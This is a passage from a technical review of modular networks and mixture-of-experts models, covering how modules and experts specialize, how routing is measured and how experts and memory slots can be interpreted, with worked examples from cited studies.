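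The modular-op networks, which route from the rule label alone, collapsed less than the modular ones and specialized slightly better. The irrelevant numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ therefore do interfere with routing, but removing them from the router's input solves only a small part of the problem.

The oracle usually had the lowest error, especially with many rules, and it learned faster. The trained modular networks generally beat the monolithic ones by a small margin. With a few rules, the monolithic networks were often about as good and sometimes better.

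The modules probably specialise poorly partly because the task does not require specialisation. Every module receives the label $c$, so a single module can learn several rules. Mittal and colleagues also used the same generic training settings throughout, tested only soft routing, and added no penalty for uneven use of the modules. Their results apply to plain training, and the researchers recommend looking for better methods.

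In the simplest version of the data, "one module per rule" is also not the only sensible way to divide the task. Suppose three modules compute $10x_1$, $10x_2$ and $-10x_1 - 10x_2$. Blending them with weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 gives

$$0.4 \times 10x_1 + 0.3 \times 10x_2 - 0.3 \times (10x_1 + 10x_2) = x_1$$

Other blends of the same three modules produce every rule whose coefficients are not too large, so a network could carry out all 32 rules with three modules and leave 29 idle. It would score as severely collapsed and poorly aligned, and the three modules' routing weights would each be close to a third for most rules. The network would still have found a compact set of reusable parts. A poor score shows that the modules do not match the experimenters' rules, but the modules may still match some other decomposition.

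### Two sub-networks and one bit of communication

Modules can also fail to specialise when the network's wiring fixes the division between them and there is no router. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, trained pairs of recurrent sub-networks with 100 neurons each. Each sub-network received its own handwritten digit. The pair had to return one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. Each sub-network could recognise its own digit and send the other only a single bit, indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

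They varied the fraction $p$ of possible connections between the two halves. A standard measure of structural modularity, $Q$, compares the share of connections inside the modules with the share expected by chance. For this network

$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

so it runs from 0, when every neuron connects to every other, to 0.5, when no connections link the halves.

Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways. In one, they froze the trained network and retrained only the final readout of one sub-network to name a particular digit. A specialized sub-network should support this for its own digit but not for the other. They warn that a readout with access to the sub-network's full state does very well on this task even if the recurrent weights are random and untrained, because the state still contains so much of the original image. They therefore forced the information through a bottleneck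 of five neurons and retrained only the weights after it. (Probes in general need controls of this kind.)

For another measure, Béna and Goodman searched for the 5% of weights most useful for naming one digit and counted how many lay in each sub-network. This method can find working sub-networks even among random weights, but they checked that it did substantially better in trained networks. For the remaining measure, which used no retraining, they kept one digit the same, varied the other, and measured how similar a sub-network's state remained.

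All three measures rose as connections between the halves became scarcer, but only at the extreme. The bottleneck and correlation measures began to rise once $Q$ passed 0.49, and the weight measure did not rise much until about 0.4. At $Q = 0.35$, which is high structural modularity, there could still be little or no specialization. By the formula, that value corresponds to about 18% of the possible connections, or roughly 1,760 in each direction. The halves need to exchange only one bit to do the task, so these connections provide far more capacity than necessary, and there is no pressure to keep information about each digit within its own half.

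### What makes specialization appear

In the journal version, Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, replaced the weight search with ablation. They trained a readout on both modules to name the digits, then blanked out one module and measured the loss of accuracy. They also put all three measures on a common scale. If $M(m,k)$ is the score of module $m$ on digit $k$ and $b$ is the score expected without any link, then

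$$\bar M(m,k) = \frac{M(m,k) - b}{1 - b}, \qquad F^m = \bar M(m,0) - \bar M(m,1), \qquad F = \frac{|F^0 - F^1|}{2}$$

Suppose a probe on one module predicts that module's own digit with 91% accuracy and the other digit with 55%, where chance is 10%. The chance-adjusted scores are 0.9 and 0.5, so $F^m = 0.4$. If the other module also scores 0.9 on its own digit and 0.5 on the other, $F$ is also 0.4. If the probes on both modules predict the same digit better, by the same margin, $F$ is 0.

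With modules of 25 neurons, specialization was still weak when $Q$ was above 0.4. Béna and Goodman then varied the data, the resources and the wiring to see what increases specialization.

Modules specialise only when the features are separable. When the two digits were often equal, knowing one revealed a lot about the other, and the modules did not specialise. They specialised more when each module received letters from a different set, since learning to read one set helps less with reading the other.

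Scarce resources also encourage specialization. When each module receives only its own digit, the number of connections between the modules matters most. When both modules receive both digits, the number of neurons matters most, because the modules have to divide the work once neither is large enough to recognize both digits. A narrow bottleneck before the output also increased specialization.

A shared readout did too. With separate readouts, the module with the more confident answer determined the output, and often one module determined most of the outputs while the other supplied it with information. Béna and Goodman point out that this is also a division of labour, but their measures detect only a division by digit.

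Specialization also changed while the network processed a single input. When many connections linked the modules, specialization dropped as soon as they began to communicate. With noisy images it continued to fall, because each time step brought new information worth sharing. When only one digit was visible, the module assigned to the other digit began to encode the visible one too. A label such as "the module for the left digit" may therefore stop being accurate within a few time steps.

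These networks are tiny, with only two modules, and connections between the modules replace the router, so the thresholds for $Q$ may not carry over to other designs.

### Why a module picks up the wrong cues

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, studied the problem mathematically, using linear networks whose training they could describe exactly. Each object in their data has features it shares with other objects, such as size, shape and colour, and identity features unique to it. A network can often predict an object's properties from either kind, but only the shared features help with objects it has never seen.

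Their data includes a case small enough to solve by hand. Object A has colour $+1$ and object B has colour $-1$. Two further inputs indicate which object is present, so the inputs are $(1, 1, 0)$ for A and $(-1, 0, 1)$ for B. The module has to output the colour, so the weights $(1, 0, 0)$ would be ideal. But gradient descent from very small weights moves along the inputs it sees, and ends at

$$w = \left(\tfrac{2}{3},\ \tfrac{1}{3},\ -\tfrac{1}{3}\right)$$

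These weights give exactly $+1$ for A and $-1$ for B, but a third of each answer comes from the object's identity. So for a new object with colour $+1$ and neither identity feature, the module outputs only $2/3$. A module that receives colour alone learns a weight of 1 and gets the new object right.

Jarvis and colleagues proved that the same results hold for every data set in their family. An undivided network mixes the two kinds of feature. Giving the recurring outputs their own module reduces the mixing, as in the example, but to end it, the module must be cut off from identity features in both its inputs and its outputs. They describe a module meant to detect red in photographs, which will learn to rely partly on the Ferrari logo if many of the red objects carry one.

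A module needs fewer examples when the division is clean. With eight objects described by three two-valued features, a network that also uses each object's identity has to be trained on all eight. A module that uses only the features needs three independent examples, and four randomly chosen objects include three such examples 91% of the time.

They tested the idea on a nonlinear network that reads an image of three digits side by side and outputs both the separate digits and the whole number, which is one of 1,000 possibilities. When the layers were shared, the whole-number task interfered with the single digits. When they split the layers into two streams, the digit stream had almost no error on either training or test images. However, they chose this split themselves, and the theory shows which splits work but not how a router could learn one.

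### When training data determine the modules

Suppose a network fits its training data perfectly. Whether its stored modules must then match the true ones depends on the data and on the size of the network. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, studied this with a "teacher" network that has known modules and a "student" that learns from the teacher's answers. Both are hypernetworks, which means that they generate weights for another network. The teacher's weight matrix for a task is

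$$W(z) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} z_m \Theta_m$$

where the $\Theta_m$ are stored matrices and the code $z$ says how much of each to use. This is the same kind of blend as in Neural Stored-program Memory, except that the weights need not be positive or sum to 1. The student sees inputs and outputs but never $z$, so it has to work out a code of its own for each task.

Schug and colleagues proved that a student that fits the training tasks perfectly can also solve every other combination of the modules, given some technical assumptions and these conditions:

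- **Coverage:** every module appears in at least one training task.
- **Connection:** the training tasks link all the modules, directly or through other modules.
- **Matching size:** the student has as many modules and hidden neurons as the teacher.

Suppose there are six modules, and the training tasks combine modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. The student has trained on every module, but it will probably fail on a task that combines 1 and 6. The order of hidden neurons is arbitrary, so the student may have stored modules 1 to 3 in one order and 4 to 6 in another. Adding tasks that combine 3 and 4 connects the two groups and forces a common order, which solves the problem. For the same reason, training tasks that use only one module each are poor preparation for combining modules, even though they seem the easiest to interpret. In the experiments, networks trained this way did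 badly on new combinations.

The number of training tasks needed grows only in proportion to the number of modules, even though the number of possible combinations grows exponentially.

But what the student recovers is the true modules "up to linear transformation", which means that each of its modules can be a mixture of the teacher's. Suppose the teacher has modules $\Theta_1$ and $\Theta_2$, and the student stores $\Theta_1 + \Theta_2$ and $\Theta_1 - \Theta_2$. It can do any task that the teacher can. For a task that needs only $\Theta_1$, it uses half of each of its own modules:

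$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\Theta_1 + \Theta_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\Theta_1 - \Theta_2) = \Theta_1$$

A plot of the weights would show two modules used together on a task with only one part. So even when the theorem applies, a stored matrix need not correspond to a single part of the task.

In their experiments, Schug and colleagues could use a linear formula to predict the teacher's codes almost perfectly from the student's, provided that the training tasks covered and connected all the modules. Fitting that formula requires the true codes, which nobody has for a task such as classifying photographs.

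The size condition was less strict in practice. A slightly oversized student learned better, but recovery got noticeably worse with more than twice as many modules as the teacher or more than eight times as many hidden neurons. This decline appeared when tasks switched modules fully on or off, but not when the amounts varied continuously. Schug and colleagues also cannot guarantee that gradient descent will reach the modular solution, even when it is the best one.

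Modules may not be necessary for this kind of generalization. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* reports that standard networks can also solve new combinations if they are large enough and their training data covers the range of tasks well. When they succeed, the parts of the task can be recovered from their hidden activity with a linear formula. Finding those parts inside a network therefore does not show that separate stored components are responsible for them.

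### Making modules compete

Changes to training can produce much stronger specialization. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided a layer of an image classifier into groups of neurons. For each image, only the group with the strongest response stays active, and the network sets the others to zero. A softmax over the strengths of the responses gives routing probabilities $q(x)$, and training adds the loss

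$$\mathcal{L}_{route} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(q(x_i)) - H(\bar q)$$

where $B$ is the number of images in a batch, $\bar q$ is their average routing, and the entropy $H$ measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. With four modules, an even blend for every image gives $\ln 4 - \ln 4 = 0$. Sending every image to the same module gives $0 - 0 = 0$. If each image goes to a single module and all four modules get equal shares, the loss is $0 - \ln 4 \approx -1.39$, the lowest value possible. The loss therefore discourages both indecision and collapse, and it does not use the image labels.

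On 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, the choice of module came to depend on the class. Rossigneux and Haroun compared their network with an ordinary one and with one whose training encouraged strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. They also removed each module in turn and measured the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on the classes that used it most and on all the others:

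| Network (middle of three hidden layers) | Mutual information, class and module | Drop on module's own classes | Drop on other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.036 | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Clustered connections | 0.049 | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Competing modules | 0.649 | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |

Accuracy before any removal was 57.8% with competing modules and 58.8% in the ordinary network, so competition reduced accuracy only slightly. The mutual information was about 18 times as high with competing modules as in the ordinary network, but still under half of the maximum of 1.39.

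Removing modules gives weaker evidence that they specialise. The gap between the effect on a module's own classes and the effect on other classes is almost the same with competition as in an ordinary network cut into four blocks. The network with clustered connections has twice that gap, although its routing carries almost no information about the class. Its modules also shared the classes much less evenly. In the next layer, competition made a clear difference, with a gap of 18.2 points compared with 6.8 in the ordinary network. Mutual information between routing and class therefore does not reliably predict the effect of removing a module.

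In another test, Rossigneux and Haroun used the same loss but kept all the modules active during training. The routing scores still came to reflect the classes, but the network did badly when it had to rely on the chosen module alone, because each module had learned to depend on the others. A heatmap of those scores would wrongly suggest that the modules were independent specialists.

The groupings were also somewhat consistent between training runs. Of the pairs of classes that shared a module in a network with four modules, 28% also shared one in a separately trained network with eight, compared with 14% expected by chance. If the eight modules came from splitting each of the four cleanly in half, the figure would be about 48%. The eight-module grouping therefore partly subdivides the four-module one, but far from perfectly.

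### Learned clusters and human categories

ImageNet classes are human categories, and a network may work better with a different division. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis, 2025) compared the two kinds of division directly. Its network compresses a sketch into 32 numbers, and one of several experts redraws the sketch from them. The experimenters used 350,000 sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. In one version a router learned which expert to use, and in the other they trained the router to give each category its own expert.

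Learned routing produced better drawings than using one expert per category. Its lowest reconstruction error was about 15.7, with seven active experts, compared with 16.6 for one expert per category. Part of the difference may come from the number of experts, but learned routing also did better at most of the other numbers tested.

The learned groups followed the categories to some extent, with exceptions that make sense for drawing. Cats drawn as a simple face often went to the same expert as human faces. With 23 active experts, horizontal and vertical pencils went to different ones. Redrawing is easier when the shapes are similar. A single expert had an error of 24.0 when trained on all five categories, but an average of 18.4 when trained on the same number of sketches from just one.

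Nikolic and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the 32 numbers. The classifiers predicted the chosen expert with 93.4% accuracy and the human category with 85.1%. Nikolic and colleagues take this as evidence that the learned groups fit the structure of the data better than the human categories do. But we should expect the expert to be easier to predict, because the router chooses it from the same 32 numbers and its training rewards clear-cut choices, while the human labels come from outside the network.

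Roughly half of the available experts stayed inactive, despite a penalty for uneven use. Among the active ones, horizontal and vertical pencils had separate experts. A comparison with the five categories would count this split as a mismatch, but the network has to redraw each pencil, so the pencil's direction clearly matters.

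## What experts and memory slots respond to in language models

A language model handles far more topics, grammatical constructions and formats than it has experts, so each expert has to handle many of them. How well people can interpret the routing depends largely on whether the kinds of text that share an expert have anything in common.

### Similar hidden states get similar scores

In each expert layer, the router multiplies a token's hidden state $h$ (its internal representation) by a learned matrix $P$ to get one score per expert, $g = Ph$. The layer runs only the $k$ highest-scoring experts and usually combines their outputs using softmax weights.

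Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the fact that this router is linear. If two tokens have nearly the same hidden state, their scores must be nearly the same too. For the hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$ of any two tokens,

$$\|Ph_i - Ph_j\| \le \|P\Pi\|\,\|\Pi(h_i - h_j)\| + \|P(I - \Pi)(h_i - h_j)\|$$

Here $\Pi$ projects a vector onto the main directions of the hidden states, and $\|P\Pi\|$ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a projected vector. The scores of two tokens can differ by at most a fixed multiple of the difference between their hidden states, plus a usually small remainder for the minor directions.

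The bound works in only one direction, because different hidden states can also get similar scores. For example, a router with two experts might take hidden states of three numbers and use the first number as the first expert's score and the second number as the second expert's score. The states $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(2, 1, 9)$ are far apart, but both get the scores 2 and 1. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found the same pattern in the middle layers of five pretrained models. Tokens with similar hidden states always had similar scores, but so did some tokens with different hidden states. They describe similarity of hidden states as both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but their results support only the claim that it is sufficient.

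However, the bound applies to the scores, not to the final choice of expert. With $k = 1$, the almost identical states $(1.01, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 1.01, 0)$ go to different experts.

The pattern also held for whole passages. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared 100 passages of web text with 100 passages of mathematics and found that passages with more similar average hidden states used more similar experts. Pairs that mixed the two sources had less similar hidden states than pairs from a single source. This explains why developers often see different experts used for different subjects. The router can send subjects to different experts without classifying text by subject, as long as earlier layers give the subjects different hidden states.

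Context changes the hidden state, so it also changes the routing. In its first layer, gpt-oss-20b routed the word "apple" to largely the same experts in an everyday sentence and in a programming context, but the overlap shrank in later layers. A label such as "the expert for fruit" could therefore be accurate for a word in one sentence but not in another.

### What load balancing hides from the router

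Developers usually add a load-balancing loss, which penalizes uneven use of the experts, to prevent collapse. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick show that this loss also affects what the router responds to. They write each hidden state in a batch as

$$h_i = \mu + \xi_i$$

where $\mu$ is what all the tokens share and $\xi_i$ is what sets token $i$ apart. If $\mu$ favoured certain experts, it would favour them for every token, and the load would be uneven. Under a simplified version of the loss, and assuming small scores, they prove that the best router makes $\mu$ add the same amount to every expert's score. Adding a constant changes neither the softmax nor the ranking. The scores 3 and 1 lead to the same routing as 8 and 6.

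If a batch contains only mathematics, $\mu$ includes the features that make text mathematical, and the loss pushes the router to ignore them. In a varied batch, those features differ between tokens, so the router can use them. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think this may be why earlier researchers saw specialization disappear when they balanced the load over small batches.

Real models also train to predict text, so the effect should be only partial. In gpt-oss-20b, trained with such a loss, tokens become more alike in the later layers but their routing does not, because the router responds weakly to the shared direction. The router in Trinity Mini, trained without the loss, does not suppress the shared direction. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the two models used different optimizers and the tokens in Trinity Mini did not become more alike with depth, so its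 router had less to suppress.

### One problem, many solutions

If experts corresponded to kinds of mathematical reasoning, two correct solutions to the same problem should use mostly the same experts. To test this, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick recorded how three mixture-of-experts models routed solutions that 60 language models had written for 30 competition problems. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the routing. They then compared pairs of sets by dividing the number of experts in both by the number in at least one.

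Routing overlapped by about 60% both for different models' solutions to the same problem and for the same model's solutions to different problems. The overlap was considerably higher for two attempts at the same problem by the same model. The routing therefore reflects which model wrote the solution about as much as which problem it solves.

Much of the 60% overlap could arise by chance. If each set contains 20 experts, a 60% overlap means that they share 15 of the 25 experts that appear in either set. In a layer with 32 experts, two random sets of 20 would share 12 or 13, an overlap of about 45%. All the texts were solutions to competition problems, so the result concerns differences within one subject and doesn't conflict with the finding that mathematics and web text use different experts.

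Routing can also differ between when a model reads a prompt and when it writes the answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave the model Ling-mini pairs of related requests, such as explaining one concept in plain and in mathematical language. Expert use was almost identical within each pair during the prompt. During the answers it stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and routing during the prompt did not predict which pairs would diverge.

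The effect was extreme in gpt-oss-20b, where a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts in the later layers until the model began to answer. This is probably because the model's answers open in a standard way, and the later layers are already preparing that opening. ERNIE 4.5, whose answers don't open in a standard way, showed no comparable overlap. The experts active in a late layer may therefore reflect the coming output more than the input text.

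### The standing committee

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for experts that a model relies on whatever the subject. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine domains and averaged each expert's routing weight within each domain. Experts that ranked among the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains became candidates. They kept the candidates that no other candidate beat on both average rank and steadiness of rank, and called them the standing committee.

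The committees had two to five members. Their share of the total routing weight varied between models and layers:

| Model and layer | Experts in the layer | Committee members | Share of routing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, layer 19 | 64 | 4 | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 33 | 128 | 5 | 67.0% |
| OLMoE, layer 8 | 64 | 2 | 29.7% |

DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has two shared experts that run on every token, bypassing the router. Its designers added them to handle common material so that the routed experts could specialize, but a committee still formed among the routed experts.

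But Wang, Xu and colleagues generally recorded the routing at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts tend to end with the same few words in every subject, and similar hidden states at that point would be enough to produce the same experts. Similarly, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that the committee probably reflects what the hidden states have in common, perhaps because the test questions share a syntax. Load balancing also discourages heavy reliance on a few experts across all tokens, so a share of 70% may occur only at certain positions in the text. However, Wang, Xu and colleagues also report results from ordinary web text that support their finding.

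The committee also depends on how many experts the model may use per token. OLMoE normally uses 8. Only 39% of its committee remained when it could use 6, and less than 30% when it could use 12 or 16.

Words such as "which", "what" and "suppose" repeatedly went to the same committee members across domains, as did "the", "a" and "in", while technical terms spread over many experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the committee controls reasoning and syntax while the other experts supply specialist knowledge. The evidence for syntax is reasonable, but sending the word "which" to an expert doesn't show that the expert controls reasoning. Accuracy collapsed when the researchers suppressed the committee in one model, but they did not suppress other experts for comparison.

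Other experts can still specialize when a committee of a few common experts receives most of the routing weight. The method keeps only domains whose routing patterns form distinct clusters, so routing varies somewhat with the subject.

### Many unrelated features in one expert

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) compares two ideas about which kinds of text share an expert. The first is that an expert handles related kinds, so one might handle anatomy, diseases and surgery. The second, which the paper calls superposed specialization, is that an expert handles a collection of narrow, unrelated kinds.

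They give two reasons to expect the second. One is that anatomy and surgery often occur in the same passage, so an expert that handled both would have to keep them apart while both were present. Anatomy and computer code rarely occur together, so they can share an expert with little interference. The other reason is that the load-balancing loss spreads text over all the experts even when a batch is mostly medical, so each expert ends up handling some medicine along with other subjects.

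Lasy and colleagues compared the ideas using a list of narrow kinds of text, which they got from a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature ideally stands for one recognizable thing, such as words for injuries. For gpt-oss-20b, the dictionary had 131,072 features, with 64 or 128 used per token.

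The next step was to find the features that cause the router to choose each expert. Expert $i$ runs if its score $g_i$ is higher than $\tau_i$, the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. The margin is

$$m_i = g_i - \tau_i$$

Suppose an expert's score is 3.2 and the threshold is 3.0, so the margin is 0.2. If a feature contributes 0.5 to the margin, removing it would lower the margin to −0.3 and the router would choose another expert. Lasy and colleagues estimated these contributions from gradients. They preferred features that raise the margin mainly on tokens where the router chooses the expert, and assigned each feature to at most one expert.

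They then took the 20 best features for each expert, had a language model describe each feature, and sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert had a single domain, all 20 features should fall into one cluster. If the features were a random selection, they would fall into about

$$50 \times (1 - 0.98^{20}) \approx 16.6$$

clusters. The actual averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, each in the deepest layer tested. The features of an expert are thus more alike than a random selection, but nowhere near a single topic.

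However, expecting a domain expert to respond to only one cluster is too strict. gpt-oss-20b runs 4 of its 32 experts on each token, so even a router that assigned each of the 50 clusters a fixed set of four experts would give each expert about six clusters on average ($50 \times 4/32 = 6.25$). OLMoE runs 8 of 64, which gives the same figure. The observed counts are still well above six, so the experts mix clusters more than this minimum requires, but the gap is smaller than a comparison with 1 suggests. The count also ignores how closely the clusters are related, so six medical clusters count the same as six unrelated ones.

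A second check does not use the clusters. Lasy and colleagues sent about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including scientific papers, legal documents and computer code, through gpt-oss-20b. For each expert, they divided each source's share of the expert's tokens by its share of the whole collection. A ratio of 1 means that the source is equally common in both. A few experts received a much larger share of code or scientific papers than the collection contained, but most ratios were close to 1 or below it. If experts specialized by source, each would have ratios near 0 for most sources and very high ratios for a few. The results are good evidence against specialization by source, though an expert might still specialize in something found across sources, such as a point of grammar.

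### Describing the routing without naming the experts

The features can also help produce better descriptions of experts. Lasy and colleagues gave a language model examples of 45 features per expert. For each feature, the examples included passages where the router chose the expert and others where the feature was active but the router chose differently. The model used these examples to write a description of when the expert runs.

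The description for one randomly selected expert in gpt-oss-20b lists words for injuries such as "bruised" and "blister", symbols and punctuation from code and citations, the ends of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. Another expert responds to both C++ preprocessor directives and "spices and herbs".

A second language model used each description to predict whether the expert was active in new passages. The description's score is the F1 of these predictions, which combines precision (the share of passages predicted to activate the expert that did) with recall (the share of passages activating the expert that were predicted to). On a small sample, the model's answers matched those of human judges about as often as the judges' answers matched each other.

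| Source of the prediction or description | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 tokens most often seen with the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages where the expert has the greatest effect | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Examples grouped by feature | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The expert was active in 15% of the test passages, so predicting "active" every time would score 0.26. For gpt-oss-20b, token statistics barely beat this baseline. The feature-based descriptions are clearly better, but roughly half of the "active" predictions based on them are wrong (precision is about 0.47).

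The middle row uses the method of *The Expert Strikes Back*, which produced the label about LaTeX commands quoted earlier. The paper reported scores above 0.8 for most experts, but half of its test passages were positive, so predicting "active" every time would score 0.67. It also drew the passages from those that activated the expert most strongly, and its scoring accepted looser matches. A label may therefore be right about an expert's strongest responses but miss much of what the expert ordinarily responds to.

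Routing can therefore be described even when no single phrase covers what an expert responds to. A rule such as "this expert runs on injury words, or citation punctuation, or diodes" still makes testable predictions. A shorter label would be easier to remember but would predict less. Longer descriptions help only up to a point. Going from 25 features to 45 lengthened the description by about 90 tokens but raised the score by only 0.03.

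The descriptions also cover only when an expert runs. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether injury words and diodes share an expert because they need the same processing, or because the expert can do two separate jobs that are rarely needed at the same time. In the first case, a single name might still fit the expert, but it would name an operation rather than a topic.

### Experts that do follow a domain

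Some experts are clearly tied to a language, a task or a behaviour. Lasy and colleagues cite studies in which some experts in multilingual models respond mostly to particular languages, a model keeps most of its quality at writing code with only half its experts, and switching off a small set of experts changes whether a model refuses unsafe requests. They accept these findings but argue that such an expert handles other inputs too. For example, Spanish may make up only a small part of what an expert known for Spanish processes in a broad mix of text.

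That reply is fair if the goal is a complete account of an expert, but it matters less for narrower purposes. Someone adapting a model to Spanish, for example, may only need to know which experts are necessary for Spanish.

### Routing by readable anchors

Another approach is to build the router so that people can read it. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, gave each expert a learned anchor vector and scored the expert by the cosine similarity between its anchor and the token's hidden state. Neurocoder matches queries with keys in the same way, but this router adds a sharpness factor that starts at 10.

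The models were small, with four layers of 256 experts, and were trained on Wikipedia text. Some experts had obvious themes, such as one that handled "tropical", "hurricane" and "storm" and another that handled superlatives like "most", "best" and "largest". In a sentence about a film released in December 1995, "film" went to an expert for "film" and "movie" with a weight of 0.95, and "December" went mostly to an expert for months. But "1995" went to two experts, one whose most common tokens were "Tri", "cost" and "red" and another whose most common were "national", "intl." and "Pol". The expert for months also processed part of the word "positive".

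Ternovtsii and Bilak then trained matching models that differed only in using ordinary linear routers. The linear version predicted text slightly better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 12.45 against 12.57. Three language models rated how well each expert's typical tokens belonged together, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average ratings for the two versions differed by less than 0.2. Specialization depended instead on the training recipe, including how it balanced the load and how many experts it used per token at first. The raters also judged that 44% to 54% of experts in either version specialized in syntax, such as punctuation, suffixes and function words, and 18% to 37% in topics.

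The advantage they attribute to anchors, that anyone can check the similarity behind each routing decision, is fairly small. An anchor is a list of 512 numbers, and people learn what it stands for by looking at the tokens that go to it. An ordinary router also has one vector per expert, a row of $P$, which researchers can study in the same way. Its score for each expert is the dot product of that row with the hidden state, and cosine similarity only removes the effect of the vectors' lengths.

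### Designs with many small experts

If experts are hard to name because there are too few of them, adding more should help. Lasy and colleagues discuss two designs from 2025 that are based on this idea. Park and colleagues found with Monet that having far more experts makes routing easier to interpret and brings each expert closer to a single concept. Yang and colleagues reached a similar but more cautious conclusion with MoE-X.

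Lasy and colleagues object that MoE-X needs more experts than is efficient for a given amount of computation. They put the usual number at 8 to 128 per layer. Kimi K3 already has 896, so ordinary models may be approaching the number MoE-X needs, for reasons unrelated to readability.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

Memory layers take this much further, with a million or more slots in place of experts. Even an ordinary feed-forward layer can be written as a memory. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives its output (leaving out constant terms) as

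$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i \phi(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function. Each key $k_i$ responds to a pattern in the input, and the layer adds the matching value $v_i$ in proportion to the response. As the title indicates, these built-in pairs come close to the features of a sparse autoencoder in how well people can interpret them, without the need to train a second network.

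The difficulty is that $x$ already mixes information from the whole context. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) removed the context in *MemoryLLM* by training models whose feed-forward layers receive only the current token's initial embedding, the vector the model looks up for that token. Each layer then responds to a token the same way in every sentence, so one can list its responses for the whole vocabulary. To come close to the performance of ordinary models, they had to restore some context in a second version, Flex-MemoryLLM.

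Jaiswal and colleagues grouped the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary by which keys responded to them, and the groups were easy to recognize: punctuation, personal names, places. They take this as support for the view that tokens with similar meanings use similar keys. But the geometry argument applies here too. Tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, and a smooth function gives similar responses to similar inputs, so the groups might appear in the embeddings before any memory is involved. The groups also come from the whole pattern of responses, so they can't be used to tell what a single key and value contribute.

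*Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) replaces the feed-forward layer with a memory of stored points and directed links between them. Researchers can inspect these points and links directly, but seeing a point's vector is only a first step towards knowing what it means.

### Changing a few slots out of a million

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model in which a memory of a million slots replaces one feed-forward layer. Each slot has a learned key and a learned value of 1,024 numbers. Each of four heads picks the 32 slots whose keys best match its query and adds up their values with softmax weights, so a token uses at most 128 slots. Lin and colleagues note that this resembles a mixture of very many tiny experts. Unlike an expert, which computes its output from each input, a slot always supplies the same value, scaled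 by its weight.

They wanted to teach the model new facts without damaging old ones, so they needed to find the slots specific to a fact. They borrowed a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log \frac{|B| + 1}{b(i) + 1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is how often the model reads slot $i$ while processing the new fact, $|B|$ is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, and $b(i)$ is the number of those batches in which it reads slot $i$. Suppose one slot accounts for 5% of the reads for a fact and is read in 9 of 1,000 ordinary batches. Its score is $0.05 \times \ln(1001/10) \approx 0.23$. Another slot accounts for 10% of the reads but is read in every ordinary batch, so its score is $0.10 \times \ln 1 = 0$. This second slot probably does something general, such as helping with grammar.

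Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, changing only the 500 highest-scoring slots at each step. Its score on a separate set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they trained all the weights of an ordinary model and 71% with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights. They used the optimizer that worked best for each method, which explains part of the difference, but changing only selected slots still caused less forgetting when all three methods used the same optimizer.

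Updating the 500 most-used slots instead of the most distinctive ones taught the model the new facts about equally well but made it forget more. Frequently used slots therefore seem to matter for other knowledge, and the routing record helps identify them. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), a follow-up, still presents it as an assumption that changing slots with common knowledge causes interference while changing task-specific slots does not.

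These results concern hundreds of slots at a time. They show that a group of slots can store a new fact with little damage elsewhere, but they don't show what any one slot held beforehand. A slot might be rarely used because it stores something specific or because it stores little of use.

### Slots with a known history

A slot's contents are much easier to identify when the model fills the slot while reading. Zhao and Jones (2026), in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, built a memory of 262,144 slots that the model rewrites as it processes a text. Each write pairs a query from one token with a value from the next, so a researcher can record which words went into which slot.

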